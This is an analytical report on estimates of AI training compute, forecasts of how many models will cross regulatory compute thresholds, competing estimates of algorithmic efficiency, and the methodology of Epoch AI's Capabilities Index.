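Outsiders can rarely check such estimates against the actual figures. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the main run, as backslashN noted.

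Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 Claude models used less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOPs of training compute sets a ceiling for those models but gives no figure for any one of them. Anthropic has a commercial interest in appearing efficient, although McCandlish said that releasing the information put the company at a competitive disadvantage, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Nesov pointed out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOPs, and probably Opus 5.5 too. The statement did change Nesov's estimate for Opus 4.x.

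None of the entries in Epoch AI's list directly contradicts the ceiling, because its five Claude models all came out in 2024 or 2025:

| AI model | Estimate (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Benchmark scores |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Benchmark scores |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Anthropic's comments on cost |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Speculative |
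| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | Speculative, by comparison with other AI models |

If Kaplan's remark about public estimates extends to earlier models, Opus 4 is the most doubtful entry. Epoch AI's notes put its training compute between 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> and 2 × 10<sup>26</sup>, a range whose midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 10<sup>26</sup>. If the "Speculative" label is read literally as a 90% interval centred on the estimate, there is about a 42% chance that the true value is below 10<sup>26</sup>. Epoch AI does not appear to have replied to Anthropic's statement or revised these entries by 5 December, the day after Kaplan's post.

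The statement also weakens a kind of inference that Epoch AI makes when it has little other evidence. It judged that GPT-4.1, Sora and several other models had passed 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP partly because their developers had so much hardware. Anthropic also has plenty of hardware. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an Epoch AI analysis, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. Much of that money pays for experiments, serving customers and other things besides a single training run. A company's total compute can therefore grow fourfold a year while the compute used to train its typical released model grows much more slowly.

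### How overestimates of recent AI models tilt the trend

Overestimates of training compute are probably larger for recent models, because early developers often published enough detail for a good estimate, while the recent leaders often do not. When the errors raise only the recent end of the trend line, training compute appears to have grown faster than it did.

A simplified case shows the size of the effect. Suppose AI models appear evenly over a window of $W$ years, and the estimates for the last fraction $f$ of them are too high by a factor $k$. Applying the least-squares formula to these errors gives a false addition to the slope, in doublings a year, of

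$$\Delta b = \frac{6f(1-f)\log_2 k}{W}$$

The table shows what a fitted growth rate of 5 times a year (a doubling time of 5.2 months) becomes after correcting for this error.

| Fitting window | Overestimated AI models | True growth per year | True doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | Last year, by a factor of 2 | 4.5 times | 5.5 months |
| 6 years | Last year, by a factor of 4 | 4.1 times | 5.9 months |
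| 6 years | Last two years, by a factor of 4 | 3.7 times | 6.4 months |
| 15 years | Last year, by a factor of 4 | 4.8 times | 5.3 months |

The error affects Epoch AI's trend since 2010 less than its trend since 2020, because the longer trend covers more years. One developer's models also make up only part of the data. If the fourfold error affected a quarter of the last year's AI models, evenly spread, the true growth in the six-year case would be about 4.8 times a year. Anthropic's statement alone is therefore a weak reason to revise the published trends, particularly as it mostly concerns models newer than those in Epoch AI's list. Future updates are at greater risk of error if compilers estimate the 2026 releases by the same methods and other developers have become similarly efficient.

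Top-5 and top-10 rules add a further bias, even when individual estimates err equally often in both directions, because overestimated AI models are more likely to make the list. Suppose an analyst picks the five highest estimates from ten AI models trained with identical compute, and the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. On average, the chosen five will appear to have used 1.6 times their actual compute if all ten estimates have "Confident" accuracy, and 2.8 times if they have "Likely" accuracy. Real AI models differ in compute, which reduces the effect, but a decline in disclosure would still make growth at the frontier look faster than it is. Changing the cutoff from 5 to 10 would not reveal this, because both cutoffs select for overestimates.

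### Forecasting how many AI models will cross a legal line

Some AI laws set thresholds for training compute, so estimates of it also affect forecasts of how many AI models regulators will have to deal with. The EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose AI with "systemic risk", a category that includes AI models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Developers know their own compute and do not need Epoch AI's figures to comply, but anyone planning a regulator's workload needs an outside estimate.

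Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast the number of AI models above each line by the end of 2028:

| Threshold | Count in April 2025 | Median forecast, end of 2028 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | about 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

To reach the medians, the count above 10<sup>25</sup> would have to double about every 18 months and the count above 10<sup>26</sup> about every eight months. The second forecast starts from just two AI models, so reclassifying a single model would halve the starting count or raise it by half. Overestimating compute also makes the forecast dates too early. If every AI model had used only a quarter of its estimated compute, and compute at every rank kept growing fivefold a year, the count above each threshold would reach a given number about ten months later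 than forecast.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reaches broadly similar numbers with a different method. It projects the compute of the largest training run from spending, chip prices and training time, assumes that the compute of other AI models is distributed below that maximum as it was in the past, and counts how many models exceed the threshold. Its median estimate is about 30 AI models above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. A constant growth rate between those dates would give roughly 120 at the end of 2028, which is inside Kumar and Manning's interval. Epoch AI's scenarios for 2030 range from 61 to 528 models, depending mainly on investment and on how many developers keep up with the leader.

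Both forecasts depend on which AI models the data contain. Kumar and Manning warn of selection effects and left 2024 out of their fit. Epoch AI's projection covers only publicly known, notable AI models with a compute estimate, and counts a base model and its later variants once. A regulator that treats each variant separately would have more models to handle. In 2023, 70 notable base models came out, but only 44 had a compute value. Epoch AI found that including models without a compute value would raise the projected number of new AI models in 2030 only slightly, from 140 to 155.

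The AI models that never met the notability criteria matter more. When Epoch AI made its projection, at least 324 AI models had probably passed 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, and only 156 of them counted as notable. Because of this gap, Epoch AI warned that the true counts could be up to four times its projections. The warning applied less to the EU threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 2025, when the largest known training run was about 50 times that size. But if the largest run grows 4.6 times a year, as Epoch AI's median scenario assumes, it will be roughly 10,000 times the threshold by the end of 2028. The threshold would then be further below the frontier than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP was in 2025, and a count based on notable AI models could miss most of the models above it.

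### Forecasts and counts so far

The record so far is too short to test the 2028 forecasts. Epoch AI lists 33 AI models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and cannot confidently rule out another 22, so even a count of past releases could be anywhere from 33 to 55 if every listed model belongs there. Six of the 25 listed models with a numerical estimate are within 20% of the threshold. One of them, Inflection-2.5, would fall below it based on the developer's statement that the model used 40% of GPT-4's compute. Epoch AI raised the estimate to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP because the model outperformed its predecessor, which had used that much.

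Epoch AI wrote on a page about large-scale AI models that the largest would pass the higher threshold, 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, in 2024 if training compute kept growing fourfold a year. The first model in its data to do so, Grok-3, came out in February 2025. Epoch AI had also projected about ten such models by 2026. Its list now includes Grok-3 and Opus 4, though Opus 4's inclusion is doubtful, and its main database adds Grok 4. The list's newest entries date from mid-2025, however, so the shortfall may only reflect missing data. Anthropic's statement is better evidence that the forecasts were too high, because it excludes most of one leading developer's 2026 releases from the count, but other developers may have trained larger models.

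A threshold defined relative to the largest training run would avoid the growing caseload, because it would rise as the largest run grew. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 14 to 16 new AI models a year will come within a factor of ten of the largest run to date between 2025 and 2028. The stability of that count is less certain than the medians suggest, because Epoch AI's scenarios for 2030 range from 3 to 56 models, with a median of 11. A relative threshold would also make every developer's obligations depend on one company's training compute. If a regulator overestimated the largest run by a factor of four, it would set the threshold four times too high and exempt models it meant to cover.

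A rising threshold has another weakness if algorithms keep improving, because an AI model of a given ability will need less compute each year. Kaplan expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without using more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in a single run, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the post. Since June 2026, Anthropic has argued for lowering the threshold for large developers to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. On Kumar and Manning's medians, the lower threshold would cover about twice as many AI models by the end of 2028. McCandlish also wants regulators to look at what AI models can do and how much they speed up research. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) had similarly recommended using compute as a first filter to pick out AI models for closer evaluation, and updating the threshold as the technology changes.

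## Algorithmic efficiency: why estimates lie so far apart

Developers keep finding better algorithms and training data, so the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls each year. Researchers disagree widely about how fast. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governments' ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a factor of roughly 2 to 6, from a single 2024 study. To keep a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP covering AI models of the same ability, a regulator would have to lower it to 10<sup>25</sup> after about 25 months at a factor of 3 a year, or after about 7 months at a factor of 60.

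### Joining two datasets

To estimate efficiency, a researcher needs each AI model's release date, training compute and performance. Compute usually comes from one dataset and performance from another, so only models that appear in both can count. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, relate the two with a simple equation:

$$S = k \ln C + b$$

Here $S$ is an AI model's capability score and $C$ is its training compute. The slope $k$ is the number of points gained when compute grows by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7) and the training method stays the same. The last term, $b$, represents the quality of the method, meaning both algorithms and data. If $b$ rises by $\Delta b$ in a year, the compute needed for a given score falls by a factor of

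$$E = e^{\Delta b/k}$$

Nobody can observe $b$ directly, so the researcher calculates it by subtracting $k \ln C$ from the score. The yearly efficiency gain can therefore also be written as

$$E = \frac{e^{g/k}}{G}$$

where $g$ is the yearly rise in score and $G$ is the factor by which compute grows each year.

This version shows how errors in the two datasets carry over to the efficiency estimate. If the compute data overstate yearly growth by a factor of 1.2, the estimated efficiency gain is too low by the same factor. So if recent AI models used less compute than outsiders think, as Anthropic says of most of its 2026 models, efficiency has probably improved faster than these estimates suggest. Compute values imputed from benchmark scores don't help, because they already assume a level of efficiency.

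The performance data determine $g$, so the choice of benchmarks can change it. But the estimate is most sensitive to $k$. Because $k$ is in the exponent, a small error in it can change the estimate severalfold.

### A halving every eight months

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compiles data on more than 400 language models from about 200 papers and the researchers' own tests. Of these models, 231 had all the information the researchers needed. They measured performance by how well each model predicted the next token in Wikipedia articles and in the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text. The study covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text.

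"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months from 2012 to 2023, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means efficiency grew by a factor of 2.7 a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3.

They tried about 90 versions of their equation and ranked them by how well each predicted data left out of the fit. Pooling the ten best gave a halving time of 7.8 months, close to the main result, but widened the interval to 1.5–17.6 months. With a halving time of 1.5 months, efficiency would grow 256-fold a year. Adjusting for differences in how the AI models split text into tokens gave a halving time of 8.0 months.

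A more direct method gave less stable results. The researchers took an older AI model and looked for later ones that matched its performance with less compute. The compute needed halved every 14.9 months when they started from Nvidia's Megatron-LM, every 6.9 months with DeepMind's Gopher and every 5.9 months with OpenAI's GPT-2. The yearly efficiency gain therefore ranged from 1.7 to 4.1 times, depending only on the reference model.

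The 90 versions also all assume that developers have equally good methods at any given date, a weakness that comparing the versions cannot reveal. Anson Ho, who co-wrote both studies, discusses this assumption in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). The researcher Parker Whitfill had argued that it could bias the estimate in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower. Ho called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". With updated data, the central estimate stayed at about 3 times a year, but the interval widened to between 1.5 and 64.

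*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that developers differ by up to a factor of 61 in the compute they need to reach a given capability. Improvements shared by all developers amounted to only a factor of 7.5 over the whole period studied. Adding an unusually efficient developer to one end of a dataset could therefore change the estimated trend considerably.

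### Sixfold a year, from twelve AI models

To get a longer record of performance than any single benchmark provides, Ho, Denain and colleagues put 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks on a common scale, using the same approach as the ECI. To estimate $k$, they needed groups of models that differed in compute but not in training method. They had enough data for only three such groups: Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families, with four models each.

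The average $k$ across the three families was 0.168, and $b$ rose by 0.297 a year among the leading AI models. That gives an efficiency gain of about 6 times a year. Allowing for the differences between families, the estimates ranged from 1 to 50 times. The same paper contains several other ways to estimate $k$:

| How $k$ was estimated | $k$ | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 only | 0.12 | 20 times |
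| Regression on compute and release date | about 0.12 (implied) | 20 times |
| Average of the three families | 0.168 | 6 times |
| Llama only | 0.18 | 5 times |
| Llama 2 only | 0.20 | 4 times |
| All AI models, ignoring release date | 0.22 | 2.7 times |

Almost all of this spread comes from $k$. Frontier scores rose by 0.55 a year. Combining that rate with compute growth of 4.5 times a year, in line with Epoch AI's figures for frontier models, reproduces every row of the table to within rounding.

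The estimate of 2.7 is probably too low. Newer AI models tend to use both more compute and better methods, so a fit that ignores dates attributes to compute some of the gains from better methods. Adding the release date to the regression cannot reliably separate the two, because they have risen so closely together.

The researchers also distrusted the low $k$ for Llama 3.1, which they could not explain, but they kept the family because they had no strong reason to exclude it. Without its four AI models, the average $k$ would be 0.19 and the central estimate would fall from 6 to about 4 times a year.

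### Catching up: 16 or 57 times a year

Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked how quickly developers can match an ability that another developer already has. This "catch-up" rate may be higher than the rate at the frontier, because followers know that the goal can be reached and can train on the leader's outputs.

Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. The index averages ten benchmarks. For each score threshold (5, 10, 15 and so on), Scher kept the AI models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to their compute over time.

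The median of the twelve slopes is 16 times a year. Scher also took an average on the logarithmic scale, giving more weight to thresholds that seemed more reliable, and got 57 times a year, rounded to 60 in the title. Much of the difference comes from the threshold of 45, where the slope is about 30,000 times a year. That slope is based on six AI models released within seven months. Leaving out this threshold lowers the weighted average to about 25 times a year.

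In the comments, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, another author of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, argued that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B largely determined the results. In Shah's view, their developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When Scher reran the analysis without the two models, the median stayed at 16 and the weighted average fell to 44. Shah withdrew the claim but thought that Grok 3 alone probably accounted for the change in the average, and preferred the median for that reason.

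Scher and Shah disagreed less about what would happen next. Scher predicted that a year after DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's September 2025 release, an AI model could match its score with about 20 times less compute, and Shah predicted about 13 times less. Shah still expected the method to overstate catch-up progress, partly because developers increasingly tune AI models to do well on benchmarks. Newer reasoning models also use more compute when answering a question, which is not included in their training compute.

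### The dispute over Artificial Analysis scores

Yafah Edelman of Epoch AI objected that the early parts of Scher's trend lines were "coming from a source we know nothing about". Scher had kept some scores, mostly for older AI models, that Artificial Analysis had labelled as estimates and not yet replaced with results from its own tests.

Scher replied that the scores looked reasonable, and that using only AI models released since July 2024 gave similar results, with a median of 17 times a year and a weighted average of 71. This is good evidence that the estimated scores did not cause the high rates. It is a limited test of the scores themselves, though, because eight of the twelve slopes already came entirely from models released after that date, so only the slopes for the four lowest thresholds could change much.

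Edelman also corrected one of Scher's reasons for preferring the Artificial Analysis index. Scher had written that many ECI scores were based on only two benchmarks, but Epoch AI requires at least four. Scher had looked at only one of two tables of results and added a note to the post saying so.

Errors in the compute data had a larger effect. An early version of the analysis gave about 200 times a year because Epoch AI's database had incorrect compute values for a few AI models, including Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B and Aya Expanse 8B. Scher's method is especially sensitive to values that are too low, because it selects the AI model with the least compute at each threshold. A top-10 rule, which selects the AI models with the most training compute, is instead sensitive to values that are too high.

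### Closed AI models with no compute estimate

Each of Scher's lines starts with the first AI model in the dataset to reach a given score, but a model missing from the dataset may have reached it earlier. OpenAI's o1 reached Grok 3's level before Grok 3 did, and plausibly with less compute, but Scher had no good compute estimate for it. With o1 included, the line would have started lower and fallen less steeply. GPT-4 starts the lines for the four lowest thresholds, although GPT-3.5 Turbo, which also has no compute estimate, had passed the lowest one a few months earlier.

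A missing AI model can make progress look too fast or too slow. Suppose the first known model to reach a score used 100 units of compute, and a year later another reached it with 10, a measured gain of tenfold. If a closed model had reached the score at the start with 40 units, the true gain would be only fourfold. If one had instead reached it at the end of the year with 2 units, the true gain would be fiftyfold. Shah expects missing closed models to make estimates too low in most cases.

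A constant difference in efficiency between closed and open developers would not change the estimated trend in frontier progress. The estimated trend would be too low if closed developers had become relatively more efficient while disclosing less. Nobody can check this without the closed developers' compute figures.

### The same algorithms at different scales

Experiments avoid some of these problems because the researchers know exactly how much compute they used. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models with and without major innovations of the past decade. Together, the innovations they tested reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so combining published improvements this way can greatly overstate their total effect.

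Adding estimates from other papers brought the explained gain at small scale to less than 100-fold, or at most about 1.5 times a year from 2012 to 2023. The rate found by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues implied a 22,000-fold gain over the same period.

Gundlach and colleagues found that scale could explain much of the gap. They compared the transformer with the LSTM, the main type of language model that preceded it. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. They extrapolated to 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, about the average for notable AI models in 2023, and estimated a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times, or 2.1 times a year.

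Most of that gain came from switching to the transformer, and some from a better balance between model size and training data. However, the estimate extrapolates from LSTM experiments that stopped at about 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP, five orders of magnitude below the target, and it is sensitive to the LSTM's exact slope.

If an innovation helps more at larger scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on the algorithm used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of transformers with a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the network for each token. Their efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by 63% a year as compute increases, while their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of 2. The 63% is what one would expect if the advantage over the LSTM rose with roughly the cube root of compute, and compute grew about fourfold a year. This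 kind of progress can continue without new inventions, but it stops if compute stops growing.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran a similar experiment with newer methods. They trained small models on up to 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, using public training recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Together they reduced it by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years, again well below the product of the separate gains. Patel and Han warn that some innovations help only in larger models, and that different benchmarks would have given different results.

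### Different data or different questions?

The path from the lowest of the observational estimates to the highest can be broken into steps:

| Comparison | Gain per year | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues to Ho, Denain and colleagues | 2.7 to 6 times | Later years, many benchmarks, some post-training |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, main method to direct method | 6 to 10 times | Same database, but measuring how fast later AI models match earlier scores |
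| That direct method to Scher's median | 10 to 16 times | Similar question, different performance index |
| Scher's median to weighted average | 16 to 57 times | Same data and question, different average |

The largest step, a factor of 3.5, comes from how Scher averaged the slopes. Changing the performance index accounts for at most a factor of 1.6, and less if other differences between the two analyses also contributed. But the direct method is unstable with either index. Ho, Denain and colleagues found annual gains ranging from 2-fold to 400-fold across capability levels, so the two medians may be close partly by luck.

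Part of the first step comes from differences in what counts as progress. The 2024 study left out post-training, the later stages that include teaching AI models to reason before they answer. Ho's essay cites an estimate that early reasoning models brought a one-time efficiency gain of roughly tenfold on some benchmarks. Spread over two years, that is about 3.2 times a year. Multiplying this by the pre-training rate of 2.7 gives about 9 times a year, although the two gains may not multiply fully. Ho's own best guess for all training is 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

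Whether to include distilled models or less certain compute estimates seems to matter less. A distilled AI model learns from a larger one's outputs, so its own training compute understates the compute needed to create it. Ho, Denain and colleagues left such models out of their main estimate. Including them lowered it from 6 to 5 times a year, though developers often do not reveal whether they used distillation. When Scher kept only compute estimates rated "Confident", the median fell from 16 to 13 and the weighted average from 57 to 47.

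Similar estimates can also measure different things. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an algorithmic gain of 3.22 times a year, with a 90% interval of 1.54 to 6.75. This figure is similar to the 2024 estimate, but it comes from the falling price of running AI models, not from the compute needed to train them. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) warns against treating such agreement as confirmation.

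The right estimate therefore depends on its use. A regulator setting a compute threshold needs the catch-up rate, including distillation, because a copy of a dangerous AI model made with less compute may be as dangerous as the original. Someone forecasting the best AI models needs the rate at the frontier. Economists use the rate too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) estimates the returns to AI research from the ratio of efficiency growth to growth in research effort. With continuous growth rates, replacing an efficiency gain of 3 times a year with one of 10 times a year would roughly double that ratio.

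## The Epoch Capabilities Index: which benchmarks and scores go in

Measuring progress over several years means comparing AI models that have rarely been tested on the same benchmarks. Running old models on new benchmarks would not help much, because they would fail almost everything. GPT-2 would score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard original mathematics problems. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues had only 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings. The ECI also has to work from whatever results exist.

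### How the index joins separate tests

Schools face a similar problem when students sit different exams. Item response theory solves it by estimating the students' abilities and the exams' difficulties together, with students who sat more than one exam providing the link. For the ECI, AI models take the place of students. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of AI model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

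$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the AI model's capability, which is its ECI, and $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. An AI model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope $\alpha_b$ determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Rearranging the equation gives the capability that a score $s$ implies:

$$C_m = D_b + \frac{1}{\alpha_b}\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

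ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML only 0.08. If one AI model scores 25% on ARC-AGI and another scores 72%, the equation puts them at about 140 and 150. This 10-point gap depends only on the two scores and the slope, because the difficulty cancels out. The same two scores on WeirdML would imply a gap of about 26 points. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, the ARC-AGI gap equals about eight months of progress and the WeirdML gap almost two years.

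Suppose a third AI model skipped ARC-AGI and scored 59% on WeirdML. Its index score would also be about 150, the same as the second model's, although the two models have no benchmark in common. The accuracy of this comparison depends on the estimates of the two benchmarks' difficulties and slopes, which come from other AI models that took both.

Benchmark scores alone don't determine the index's scale, because adding 10 to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues set the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI instead fixes the index scores of two AI models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

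### Which benchmarks enter, and who ran them

The current index covers 264 AI models and 59 benchmarks, which Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* sorts by where the scores come from:

| Source of the scores | Benchmarks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's own tests | 13 | FrontierMath, GPQA Diamond, SWE-bench Verified |
| Outside leaderboards | 32 | ARC-AGI-2, OSWorld, METR's time horizons |
| AI developers' reports | 14 | MMLU, GSM8K, WinoGrande |

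The index started with nearly 40 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, and had 41 in June 2026. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated. It leaves out leaderboards that rank AI models by head-to-head votes, because the index's equation needs a score between 0 and 1. Ho and colleagues thought their earlier selection of benchmarks probably leaned towards mathematics and reasoning.

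METR's time horizons are now one of the ECI's inputs, so the two measures agree partly because one is used to calculate the other. The ECI also weights benchmarks arbitrarily because it counts each one as a single item. Standard item response theory uses the answer to each question, but Epoch AI uses overall scores because many benchmarks publish nothing else. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would therefore roughly double its influence.

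Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that developers may report only their best results. Epoch AI relies on its own tests and independent leaderboards to limit the resulting bias. If all developers inflated their scores on a benchmark equally, the benchmark would look easier and the AI models' estimated capabilities would hardly change, but unequal inflation would distort comparisons between models. Epoch AI cites some evidence that developers of open-weight AI models, which anyone can download, tune more aggressively for benchmarks, so the gap between open and closed AI models may be larger than the index suggests.

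The choice of subject can change the ranking of the leading AI models. To calculate a domain-specific score, Epoch AI keeps the benchmarks' estimated difficulties and slopes but recalculates each model's capability using only that subject's benchmarks. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Barry and Lee (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an overall ECI of 166, two points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra scored 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, three points behind Fable. An index with more coding benchmarks could have put Fable first.

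Anthropic has an internal version of the index that uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them its own. According to a reference page titled *Epoch AI*, scores from the internal and public versions are not directly comparable because too few results link their data.

### Which of an AI model's scores count

An AI model enters the index only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, after adjusting for guessing and known errors. Scores near 0% or 100% carry little information because the curve is almost flat there. Using a simplified version of the index, the essay *a benchmark is a sensor* roughly estimates that a score of 50% on the hardest part of FrontierMath would place an AI model at 161.6, give or take 0.75 points, while 95% would place it at 176, give or take 4.

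Many AI models can run at several effort settings. Epoch AI takes the highest score on each benchmark, so one model's ECI may combine results from different settings. This suits a measure of a model's best performance, but the highest of several noisy results is too high on average. With five equally good settings and a random error of 2 percentage points in each score, the highest score would be about 2.3 percentage points too high on average. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, that adds about one ECI point for a model that should score 50%. If recent models have more settings than older ones, the trend will be slightly too steep.

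Epoch AI also excludes AI models released before 2023, because it has few scores for them. This cutoff sets the start of the period used to fit the trend, and it affects the trend more than most of the other choices do.

### Errors in FrontierMath

On 12 June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath, after an audit found errors in 42% of the problems. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. The benchmark's original reviewers had expected far fewer errors. A second review of a random sample had found that about 5% of problems needed correcting, a rate Epoch AI compared to those of other major benchmarks.

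The corrections raised scores for all models but left the rankings broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a news page that relays Epoch AI's posts. One would expect similar rankings if the faulty problems had made every AI model lose marks at about the same rate.

Some AI models have results only on the old version. Epoch AI keeps those results but rescales them so that the highest achievable score counts as 100%. It estimates that 43% of the problems in the main set (Tiers 1–3) and 40% of the hardest problems (Tier 4) are faulty. An AI model that solved 40% of the old main set therefore gets 40/57, or 70%. This assumes that every faulty problem is impossible to get right, which is probably too strict for some of them.

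A correction can change the estimated capability gaps between AI models without changing their ranking. Epoch AI lists GPT-5 nano at 8% on the old version and GPT-5 mini at 19%. Rescaling raises these scores to 14% and 33%. If the benchmark's slope stayed the same, the implied capability gap would widen by only 13%. Under the same assumption, two AI models at 40% and 50% would move to 70% and 88%, and the gap between them would become 2.7 times as wide. Refitting the slope and adding other benchmarks would shrink this effect in the index. But an uncorrected error rate compresses the top of a benchmark, where the newest AI models are, so it tends to hide recent progress.

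### What the robustness checks found

Ho and colleagues tested several of these choices on their original data. Their central estimate for the leading AI models is 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67.

| Choice | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 100 random subsets | Median 0.54 a year, 95% of results from 0.43 to 0.64 |
| Start date | AI models from before 2023 added | 0.42 a year (0.37 to 0.46) |
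| Minimum scores per AI model | Three instead of four | Similar capabilities, more outliers |
| Anchor | Other benchmarks, or two AI models | Very small changes in capabilities |
| Curve | Straight line cut off at 0% and 100% | Explains 86.8% of the variation, against 86.4% for the S-curve |

Dropping benchmarks at random barely changes the typical estimate, so the trend does not depend on one or two of them. But the spread of estimates across subsets is about as wide as the published interval, so which benchmarks were available matters roughly as much as the scatter of AI models around the trend line. All the subsets came from the same 38 benchmarks, so if that list leans towards mathematics, random subsets of it will too.

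The start date made the largest difference. With the older AI models included, the frontier advances about a quarter more slowly, so a gain that would take three years at 0.55 units a year takes almost four. Excluding the older models is reasonable, because Ho and colleagues call the earlier results much less reliable and the slower rate may also reflect a real change of pace. Forecasters should still know that the 0.55 figure depends on that exclusion.

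They also looked for signs that developers tune their AI models to particular benchmarks. Among benchmarks created in 2024 or later, they compared 9 on which at least one major developer had published a result with 10 on which none had. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the first group, or about two and a half months of progress at the central rate. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps nearly as large (the average p-value was 0.22), so the difference could be chance. But with only 19 benchmarks, the test could easily have missed a modest amount of tuning.

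### The Bayesian revision of November 2026

Ho and colleagues chose the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimized the squared errors in the predicted scores. Their error bars showed how far one value could move before the total error rose by 5%, a threshold that has no direct meaning as a probability. On 4 November 2026, Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian method, which produces a distribution of plausible values. Álvarez and Barry (2026) say in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the change was made to get better-justified uncertainty estimates and to compare AI models directly.

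An AI model's published ECI is now the average of its distribution, with an interval that covers the middle 90%. The new method also estimates how noisy each benchmark is, so results from noisier benchmarks count for less.

Direct comparison helps when two intervals overlap. In scores that Epoch AI published before the revision, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had an interval of 142.6 to 147.3, and OpenAI's o3 had one of 145.3 to 148.5. Those ranges alone don't give the probability that o3 was ahead, because some errors, such as misjudging a benchmark that both models took, move both scores together. The Bayesian method generates thousands of plausible sets of scores for all models, and the share of sets in which o3 leads is the probability that it is ahead.

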